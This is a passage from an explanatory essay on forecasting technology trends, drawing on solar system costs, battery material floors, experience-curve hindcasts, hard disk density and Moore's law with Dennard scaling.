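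A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, and the word count is a crude measure of interaction. Basnet and Magee expected at most a medium correlation because their version of the theory includes another factor that they did not measure. Their result supports the general claim that more interaction means slower progress. It does not test d*, because a word count for a whole technology does not identify the slowest component, and it is not evidence for or against the prediction about staircases.

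### Solar power: cheap modules, costly installation

Solar power has the detailed cost records that such a test needs. Module prices have followed a straight experience curve, but a household has to buy a whole rooftop system. *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy et al., 2025) estimates the cost of each part of a typical American home system from 2010 to 2024. The table gives these costs in dollars per watt at 2024 prices, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

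| Part | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 | Change, 2010 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 3.28 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −88% |
| Inverter | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | −37% |
| Other hardware | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.62 | −13% |
| Installation labour | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −85% |
| Other soft costs | 3.22 | 2.05 | 1.64 | −49% |
| Whole system | 9.23 | 3.61 | 3.25 | −65% |

Soft costs are the costs other than equipment, such as labour, permits, finding customers, overheads and profit. If the whole system's cost had fallen as fast as the module's, it would have been about $1.13 per watt in 2024. The module made up 36% of the system's cost in 2010 and 12% in 2024, so free modules would now reduce that cost by only about an eighth. The system's cost fell by about 12% a year between the 2010 and 2017 benchmarks and by about 1.5% a year over the next seven years.

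This matches the pattern of the 90/10 example, but two complications weaken it as a test. First, the method changed. In 2017 the researchers began to include soft costs they had previously left out, and from 2022 they assumed a more expensive type of inverter, which raised the hardware share. Second, American module prices also stopped falling quickly after 2017, so the fast part stalled along with the slow ones. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Residential PV* (2025) gives a 2024 module price of $0.39 per watt in the United States and $0.10 on the global spot market. Even at the global price, the system would have cost about $2.96 per watt in 2024, which is 18% less than in 2017. The cost had fallen 61% in the seven years before that.

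According to Ramasamy and colleagues, the cost of large solar farms fell by 83%, from $6.94 to $1.15 per watt, and soft costs including labour were 37% of the total in 2010 and 38% in 2024. Because soft costs fell about as fast as hardware costs, they did not become a bottleneck as they did in residential solar. The two cost trends therefore looked quite different even though both kinds of system used the same modules. Even so, the cost of solar farms has hardly changed since 2021, which Ramasamy and colleagues attribute partly to disrupted supply chains, labour shortages, and more expensive land and grid connections.

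Customer-reported prices for home systems lead to a similar conclusion. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025) finds that falling module costs drove most of the decline in installed prices up to 2014. Prices have since fallen by only $0.10 to $0.20 per watt a year, mostly through changes in soft costs and minor hardware. Those two categories now make up roughly 80% of the median residential price of $4.00 per watt, which includes loan fees for some customers. More recent prices are lower but show no return to the earlier pace of decline. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* gives $2.95 per watt for a home system in early 2025. pv magazine (2025) reports that the median quote on the online marketplace EnergySage was $2.48 in the first half of 2025, matching the record low of the previous six months.

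Soft costs fell a long way after 2010, and in a 2023 study Magdalena Klemun, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney (of the model above) and Jessika Trancik tested whether this was because installers and permit offices had become more efficient. They distinguished soft costs from soft technology, meaning the practices, such as permitting rules and installation routines, that help to determine those costs. Better hardware can reduce soft costs even if soft technology doesn't improve. A more efficient panel produces more power per square metre, so a crew has fewer panels to mount for the same output.

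MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware* reports that the cost of solar systems has fallen by more than 99% since 1980 and that soft technology contributed only 10% to 15% of the decline. Module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which lowered the cost of the whole system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came from lower soft costs.

The two parts in the 90/10 example are independent, but in solar power, gains in module efficiency have also lowered the cost of parts whose own methods barely improved. A forecaster who extends the past decline in soft costs is therefore in effect assuming that efficiency will keep rising, yet Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports that the typical efficiency of residential modules did not change between 2022 and 2024.

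No physical limit keeps soft costs high, and they are about half as high in Germany as in the United States, according to MIT News. But good permitting practices tend to stay in one country, while manufacturers ship better panels everywhere. Klemun and her co-authors found that countries with better soft technology 20 years ago still led, and that the countries behind them had not improved much.

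### Battery materials: a floor that moved

Material costs limit how far improvements in manufacturing can reduce the cost of a battery. A lithium-ion cell needs a certain amount of each ingredient, and factory experience doesn't make nickel cheaper to mine. In a cost breakdown from the Volta Foundation, a battery industry body, the cathode (the positive electrode, which contains the costliest metals) accounts for 51% of a cell's cost, the anode 12%, the electrolyte 7%, and labour and manufacturing 24%. On those figures, if other costs stayed the same, eliminating labour and manufacturing costs would still leave a cell at 76% of today's cost.

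Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019) used this reasoning to forecast battery prices in *Learning only buys you so much*. Ordinary experience curves implied that prices would fall below $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2030. The paper called this unrealistic because the curves ignore the practical lower bound set by the cost of essential materials.

The reasoning is sound for a fixed battery chemistry, but the chemistry changed. The standard car battery of 2019 had a cathode containing nickel and cobalt. *Batteries and Learning Curves*, a post on the blog Energy Explained, reports that carmakers have since moved towards cathodes of lithium iron phosphate, which contain neither metal, and that this brought significant savings. Hsieh and colleagues had themselves recommended moving away from nickel and cobalt. The post also reports that the feared rise in metal prices did not happen, and that lithium and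 cobalt cost no more after inflation than in 2019.

Ferioli and his co-authors had allowed for this possibility ten years earlier. Competition directs research towards the most expensive component, and replacing it can restart a cost decline that had begun to flatten. They thought this might explain some kinks in the long price record of solar modules, where the high cost of crystalline silicon had encouraged work on thin films.

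The price floor set by a material applies only to one design, and its height depends on how easily engineers can do without the material. The blog post predicts that battery prices will reach an absolute floor between 2030 and 2035. Like the 2019 estimate, that prediction is based on the raw materials and other fixed costs of batteries that manufacturers already know how to make.

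## How well past technology trends predicted the future

Researchers can use hindcasts to measure how often simply extending a trend line gives a good forecast, since single cases such as batteries and rooftop solar cannot show this. In a hindcast, a researcher picks a past date, fits a formula to the data up to then, forecasts the later years and compares the forecast with what happened.

### Six formulas on 62 technologies

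Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six formulas for predicting unit cost. They tested 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on unit cost and production. Their "Moore's law" covers any cost that falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, the experience curve, cost depends on cumulative production. In Goddard's law it depends on annual production, so only economies of scale lower it. The other three formulas were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of time and cumulative production proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, and a combination of cumulative and annual production.

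Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Nagy and colleagues used home solar electricity prices up to 2009 to forecast a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21. Because the ranges show expected error rather than confidence limits, an outcome outside them would not be very surprising.

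### The random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues forecast from the best-fitting line through the past, even when the latest price lay well off it. Solar power had become more expensive shortly before 2009, so their forecast opened with a sharp fall in the first year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. If y_t is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, their model is

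y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K, the volatility. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, the model's forecasts for all later years are 10% higher too, whereas a fitted line assumes that the price will return to it.

The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. Those changes add up to the difference between the last price and the first, so the prices in between have no effect on it. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift, and its expected squared error is

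K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies any error in it by τ. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that, error in the drift adds more to the variance than future shocks do. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of K.

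| Horizon | 5 yearly changes in the record | 15 | 33 | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Short records need a further allowance for error because K is also estimated. Estimating K doubles the expected squared error (relative to the estimated K²) when m is 5 and adds 7% when m is 33.

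Volatility (K) varies widely between technologies, and fast improvers are the most volatile. In logarithms, milk production in the United States improved by about 0.02 a year with a volatility of 0.02, transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs fell by 0.84 a year with a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

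Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for how forecast errors grow on 53 technologies, using 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond let each year's change carry over 0.63 of the previous year's shock, the errors matched the predicted distribution. The match is partly built in, since they chose 0.63 to fit the size of these same errors. Estimates from the individual price records average only about 0.25, a value that their test rejects.

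Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved steadily as they used longer records of past data, from 4 yearly changes up to 16. If slopes changed often, shorter records would have done better because older data would have been misleading. However, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically detectable up to 11 years ahead, and there is less data beyond that.

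### A forecast with its error band

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the log of the cost, with an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The central forecast for 2024, 11 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.1), or $0.27 in 2013 dollars. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(11 + 121/33) = 0.57. Two standard deviations either way give a 95% band from $0.09 to $0.86. Correcting for correlation between yearly shocks raises the standard deviation to 0.77 and widens the band to $0.06 to $1.28.

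In 2013 dollars, the National Laboratory of the Rockies' module prices for 2024 were about $0.29 in the United States and $0.075 on the global spot market. The U.S. price is almost exactly on the forecast, while the global price is just below the simple band and inside the corrected one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the whole distribution of errors and did not count how many outcomes fell inside a band. Their result implies that if squared errors are twice as large as the simple formula predicts, a band meant to hold 95% of outcomes holds roughly 83%. The corrected band should hold close to 95%, at least for technologies like those in the sample.

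### Time or cumulative production

Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well but have different implications for policy. A government can make a technology cheaper sooner by subsidising it if cumulative production drives costs down, as in Wright's law, but not if costs fall with time regardless of production, as in Moore's law.

Historical records rarely separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of cumulative production, because production itself usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production x grows as e^(rt), then t = ln(x)/r and cost is proportional to x^(−a/r). This is a perfect experience curve, and it appears even if production has no effect on cost. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the relation holds closely across their 62 technologies.

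Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the random-walk analysis for 51 technologies, relating the yearly change in log cost to the yearly change in log cumulative production. In the solar record, log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and the experience exponent was 0.380. Their product, 0.121, equals the yearly fall in log price. The experience curve did only slightly better than the time trend, even though the researchers gave it the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has.

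Large swings in production would help separate the two explanations, but cumulative production smooths out those swings. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is roughly tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in annual production, where g is production's growth rate. If annual production grows by an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of cumulative growth is only about 2.2 points, so cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate.

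Causation may also run the other way, since a lower price can raise demand and therefore production. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link, and the older studies they cite disagree. One found experience curves far better than time trends. Another found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. This matters for forecasts when production growth changes. If growth in solar's cumulative production dropped from 0.318 to 0.10 a year, the log price would fall by 0.038 a year under the experience curve but still by 0.121 under the time trend.

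### What the samples leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil. It is reasonable to forecast only technologies that have improved so far, but this test used the whole record, including years that the hindcasts treat as unknown. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would pass. The hindcasts therefore provide little evidence about how often an improving technology stops improving for good.

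Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, which excluded technologies that were abandoned early. They included every record they could find that met their conditions. Lafond and colleagues drew their data from published experience curves and admit that it probably has a strong sample bias.

Farmer and Lafond's sample is also unbalanced, since 39 of its 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and four are computer hardware. Longer records count for more, because the number of possible hindcasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. Milk, with 79 years of slow, steady improvement, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond report similar results when they weight all technologies equally or discard a random half of them. These checks show that the result does not depend on a few technologies, but they cannot correct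 for technologies missing from the sample.

### Sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt leaps in 38 historical trends. It measured each leap by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the leap is 95 years.

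By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Many of these jumps appeared in records too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump of a century or more that the researchers judged a clear break with the past, and ten events caused all of those jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, conventional explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same comparison. The ratings of the best chess programs and the energy of particle accelerators showed no jump of even ten years.

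AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, though its author expected only some of those to meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

A hidden component explains some of the jumps in past trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Range was the bottleneck, and once it was long enough, 16 years of speed gains appeared in the transatlantic record at once. Anyone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

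The investigation counted only progress that came early. It has nothing to say about how often a trend slows down.

### Hard disks: a trend that broke

The areal density of hard disks, the number of bits stored on each square inch of disk, rose from 2,000 in 1956 to 100 billion in 2005, according to Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*. That is a doubling about every two years.

Kryder and Kim's *After Hard Drives* (2009) assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a two-disk, 2.5-inch drive would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. Others in the industry expected similar growth, including a Hitachi planner quoted in The Register's *HDD data density to hit 2.4Tb/in² 'by 2014'* (2009), who forecast a sixfold increase within five years. But growth had already begun to stall. The table uses rates from *The Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024), a talk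 by an IBM researcher who works on tape, a rival to disk.

| Period | Growth in disk density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 1998–2002 | 108% | 0.9 years |
| 2003–2009 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% | 27 years |

At 40% a year, density would have grown about 40-fold between 2009 and 2020. At the rates in the table it roughly doubled.

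The stall has a physical cause. Each bit is a patch of magnetic grains, and a smaller bit needs smaller grains to give a clear signal. But the energy that holds a grain's magnetisation in place shrinks with its volume, and below a certain size ordinary heat can flip it and corrupt the data. Engineers can use a material that resists flipping better, but then the write head must produce a stronger magnetic field, and Lantz reports that disks have reached the limit of known materials for doing so. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* calls this the magnetic recording trilemma.

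The hard drive industry knew that its existing recording method had a limit. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a Seagate presentation, shows 40% growth continuing to 2020 but also warns that the existing method would reach only 0.5 to 1 trillion bits per square inch before further innovations were necessary. That estimate held up well, since products reached 1.26 trillion in 2023. The forecast was wrong about when the successor, heat-assisted recording, would arrive. This method uses a laser to warm each spot for under a nanosecond so that a weaker magnetic field can write to it. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* reports that Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012, but that commercial success took another decade.

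Meanwhile, manufacturers fitted more disks into each drive. Filling the case with helium reduces turbulence and allows thinner disks, and by about 2020 an 18-terabyte drive contained nine. Drive capacity therefore kept rising while density barely increased, but each extra disk and head added cost. On DSHR's Blog (2016), David Rosenthal, who studies the economics of digital archiving, calculated that storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what the old trend predicted. The slowdown had begun in 2010, before the floods in Thailand that disrupted disk factories.

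Such a miss would have been unlikely under the random-walk formula. Farmer and Lafond's record for disks has 20 yearly values and a volatility of 0.32. Four years ahead, their corrected 95% band extends to between six and seven times the forecast price. The density limit on Seagate's own chart was a better warning than anything in the price history.

Heat-assisted drives are now on sale. Shilov (2026) reports in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* that customers will begin testing 50-terabyte models in 2027. TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) gives their capacity as more than 5 terabytes per disk, whereas Kryder and Kim's forecast implied 20 terabytes on a smaller disk by 2020.

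## Moore's law: which trends lasted and which stopped

Hard disks stalled when they reached a physical limit. Computer chips reached one in the early 2000s, and clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The two had risen together for so long that they looked like a single trend. Gordon Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that his "law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart.

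### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made an argument about cost. Putting more circuit elements (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a flaw, so fewer of them work. So at any time, some number of elements gives the lowest cost per element. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore drew a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and extended it ten years to forecast 65,000 elements by 1975.

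Moore's forecast held up well. The most complex chip he plotted for 1975 had about 32,000 elements, one doubling short of the target. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 into its sources. The table adds to his breakdown the number of doublings and each source's share of them.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
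|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

Moore measured the contributions of larger chips and finer lines and attributed the rest to cleverness, such as wasting less area on the gaps between devices. Larger chips required fewer flaws in the silicon, and he saw no fundamental law preventing this. He thought line widths could improve at least as much again as they already had. But there was less room left for cleverness. The densest chip of 1975, a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed its elements side by side, and Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980.

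Twenty years later, Moore checked this forecast and found that his reasoning had been better than his conclusion. He had allowed five more years of yearly doubling because he knew that Intel was about to release larger CCD memories. They never reached the market, because radiation from the chips' own packaging could erase the stored data, and yearly doubling ended at once. Growth after that was slightly faster than a doubling every two years, and close to what larger chips and finer lines would give by themselves. On the figures in the table, those two factors give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years.

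The breakdown made a large difference. Yearly doubling would have multiplied the count by about 1,000 between 1975 and 1985, while doubling every 1.7 years multiplies it by about 57. The total up to 1975 gave no sign of this slower growth.

Later processors stayed close to the new slope. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues compiled data on 790 processors in *CPU DB* and found that the transistor count had grown 16,000-fold in the 25 years after Intel's 80386 of 1985. That is 14 doublings, or one every 1.8 years.

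The sources of growth had changed, however. Finer features alone shrank the area of a transistor almost 4,000-fold, which accounts for about 12 of the 14 doublings. Chips had at most tripled in area. The effective number of drivers had fallen from 2.9 in Moore's table to about 1.3. By that measure the trend in transistor count had become fragile, yet the count kept doubling. The measure depends on how finely one divides the drivers, and "finer features" covers many separate advances in lenses, light sources, chemicals and machinery.

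### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained why. The transistor in question is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel beneath, and the switch turns on when that voltage passes a threshold. Dennard and his co-authors at IBM shrank everything by the same factor κ, which in practice has been about 1.4 per generation of chips:

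1. Divide every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate. Each transistor then takes up 1/κ² of its former area.
2. Divide the voltages by κ and multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the electrons move at the same speed as before.
3. The current I falls by a factor of κ. So does the capacitance C, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the transistor.
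4. The switching time is proportional to CV/I, where V is the voltage, so it also falls by a factor of κ and the clock can run κ times as fast.
5. The power of each circuit is V × I, which falls by a factor of κ².
6. The area fell by κ² as well, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

The IBM researchers tested the rules with κ = 5 by building two transistors, with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 angstroms thick. (An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The two behaved much alike when the researchers multiplied the smaller one's voltage and current by five.

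With κ = 1.4, each generation therefore fits about twice as many transistors into the same area and runs them 40% faster, with the same power and heat. This lasts only as long as the voltage keeps falling. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to CV², so most of the saving disappears if the voltage stays constant.

| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls, clock 40% faster | Voltage constant, clock 40% faster | Voltage constant, clock unchanged |
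|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | ×1.96 | ×1.96 | ×1.96 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.36 | ×0.71 | ×0.71 |
| Power per mm² | ×1 | ×1.96 | ×1.4 |

In the middle column, five generations multiply the heat from each square millimetre by 29.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off should conduct nothing, but some current always leaks through. Electrons in the channel have a range of thermal energies, and a few have enough to cross the barrier that should hold them back. The threshold voltage V_th sets the height of that barrier, and the leakage current is proportional to

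e^(−V_th / (α × kT/q))

Here kT/q is the thermal voltage, which depends only on temperature and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The number α describes how well the gate controls the barrier. It is always greater than 1 and is typically about 1.3.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives a rule of thumb that leakage grows about tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction in threshold voltage. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so a cut to 400 raises leakage about 10,000-fold. This was harmless at first because leakage started out so small. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, leakage had become a noticeable part of total power, and designers could not lower the threshold much further.

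That also limited how far designers could lower the supply voltage. A transistor's speed depends on the gap between its supply and threshold voltages, so lowering only the supply makes the chip slower. Designers could still trade speed against energy. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain that the best compromise lets leakage use about 30% as much power as switching does. They found that supply voltage had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation.

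Dennard and his co-authors identified the problem in 1974, writing that this part of the transistor's behaviour does not scale and that a designer who wants a chip to work at room temperature has to accept it. According to a forum answer headed *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a 1995 paper co-written by Dennard described the problem in more detail and concluded that leakage would remain a relatively small problem up to 2004. The paper's guidelines stopped at 2004, so this was not a forecast of a break in that year. Still, anyone who wanted to know how long the voltage could keep falling could have learned more from these papers than from the chart of clock speeds.

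Current also leaked through the gate insulator, which had become only a few atoms thick. Intel reduced this leakage in 2007 by switching to a different insulating material, but no change of material removes the thermal energy of electrons.

### Clock speeds, cores and specialised chips

Chipmakers had never followed Dennard's recipe exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, and they used pipelining to raise clock speeds faster than transistors improved. Pipelining splits the handling of an instruction into many short stages, so less has to happen in each tick of the clock. According to the National Research Council, a tick lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of one basic circuit at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 times that delay in 2003–2004. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes processors of the early 2010s would have run at only about 500 megahertz.

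Clock speed rose because transistors got faster and pipeline stages got shorter, but the shorter stages added heat that Dennard's rules did not allow for. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. By then the fastest chips used close to 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove.

None of this was visible in single-processor performance, which grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years and then slowed sharply. Heat did not limit performance until there was no room for more of it. That room was easy to measure, though, because power consumption also rose along a line on a logarithmic chart, with a known ceiling.

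Sources differ on when clock speeds stopped rising. Danowitz and colleagues say they stagnated from 2000. The Next Platform, a trade publication, dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007 and notes that processors now rarely run much above 3.5 gigahertz.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip because a core's power use rises steeply with its speed. The National Research Council reports that, after removing the effect of better manufacturing, the power of Intel's processors from the i486 to the Pentium 4 rose in proportion to performance^1.73. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as an i486 built with the same technology would have been, and used 23 times the power. By the same relation, halving a core's performance cuts its power by a factor of 2^1.73, or 3.3. Two such cores together match the original core's performance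 on 60% of its power. Running them faster, at the original core's full power, makes their combined performance about a third higher than the original's.

Adding cores speeds up only work that splits into parallel parts, and by Amdahl's law the remaining serial work limits the total speedup. It also does not restart the old trend, because at constant voltage each generation still increases the number of transistors faster than it reduces the energy each one uses. The National Research Council expected chips with many cores to reach the same power limit within a few years.

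The other response was to build hardware for particular tasks. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and organising instructions, which a circuit built for one kind of calculation mostly avoids. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that reformulating a problem to need less computation can change the power required by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, and that specialised hardware can improve both speed and energy use. Some savings of this kind run out, as did the gains Moore attributed to cleverness. Danowitz and colleagues found that better circuits and processor designs had cut power eightfold compared with a scaled-up 80386, but this saving had stopped growing.

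Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat would eventually have melted the chip. This is persuasive for the years before 2005. Since then, designers have kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds down and leaving parts of the chip idle. Increasing transistor counts required only smaller features or larger chips, and manufacturers had many ways to achieve both. Raising clock speeds at a tolerable power required lowering the voltage, and a single physical quantity, the thermal voltage, stopped it from falling. The clock speed trend therefore broke first, even though both trends had looked equally steady on a chart.

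### What it cost to stay on the line

Transistor counts kept growing at the same pace partly because the industry spent more and more on increasing them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers times the productivity of each. They found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the rate of doubling stayed the same, each researcher's contribution must have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was.

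The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace. If effort had stopped growing, a doubling time of two years would have become about four years after a decade. This assumes that productivity falls at a fixed rate each year. If it falls because each doubling is harder than the last, slower progress would also slow the decline. The 6.8% figure probably overstates the difficulty somewhat, since part of the research went into reducing leakage and power, which density does not measure.

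By 1995, Moore worried more about money than physics. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. It processed no more wafers (the discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips) per hour, though each wafer had 16 times the area. Equipment cost per unit of silicon had therefore risen about 60-fold, but the number of transistors on that silicon had risen several thousand-fold, so the cost of a transistor kept falling. Moore also extrapolated the industry's revenue as a share of world output. It was about 0.1% in 1986, and on that trend it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Since that is impossible, he concluded that the industry's growth had to slow and that finance would come to control the pace of technical progress.

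Moore's main technical worry was lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths, and he saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, though he recalled that some people, himself included, had made the same prediction about one micrometre. Manufacturers nevertheless used optical lithography for every processor in the database of Danowitz and colleagues, which goes down to 32 nanometres (0.032 micrometres). To print the finest features, they put water between the lens and the wafer and exposed some layers more than once with offset patterns.

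The intended successor was extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines need a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. Its developers in the late 1990s hoped to have it in factories by the mid-2000s, but Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began high-volume production with it only in 2018 and 2019. Heat-assisted recording in hard disks was delayed as long, and disk makers had no comparable substitute. Chip density kept rising because chipmakers could still print finer features with the old light by using extra exposures, though this made each wafer more expensive.

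### Density, cost and power in 2025 and 2026

The newest chips in volume production belong to the 2-nanometre generation, which TSMC began making in late 2025. The name does not give the size of any part. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers have completed four times as many designs for this generation as they had for the previous one at the same stage. According to *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026), one plant was already producing 20,000 wafers a month in July 2026.

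Demand for the new generation is strong, but the technical step is small by historical standards. Compared with its 3-nanometre process, which entered production three years earlier, TSMC advertises at least 15% more transistors in the same area, and either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed. One generation of Dennard scaling gave 96% more transistors and 40% more speed at the same power. If every generation took three years and brought the same gains, with density up 15%, density would double about every 15 years, and work per unit of energy would double every six to seven years from manufacturing improvements alone. These projections rest on a single generation, and the preceding ones brought larger gains in density. The 15% figure also describes a whole chip, including memory cells, which shrink more slowly than logic.

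*2nm Chips Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes a newer transistor design, gate-all-around, in which the gate surrounds the channel instead of covering three sides of it. This improves the gate's control and brings α closer to 1. But even at α = 1, leakage at room temperature rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage (26 mV × ln 10), so better gates can recover part of the lost voltage scaling but can't restart the trend.

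Chipmakers also fit more transistors into a product by joining several chips in one package, which revives the first source in Moore's table, larger chips. TSMC's two main methods are CoWoS, which places chips side by side on a shared base, and SoIC, which stacks them. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) covers the expansion of both alongside the new 2-nanometre factories. The transistor count per package can therefore keep growing quickly while density hardly grows, and a chart that mixes single chips with packages would hide the change.

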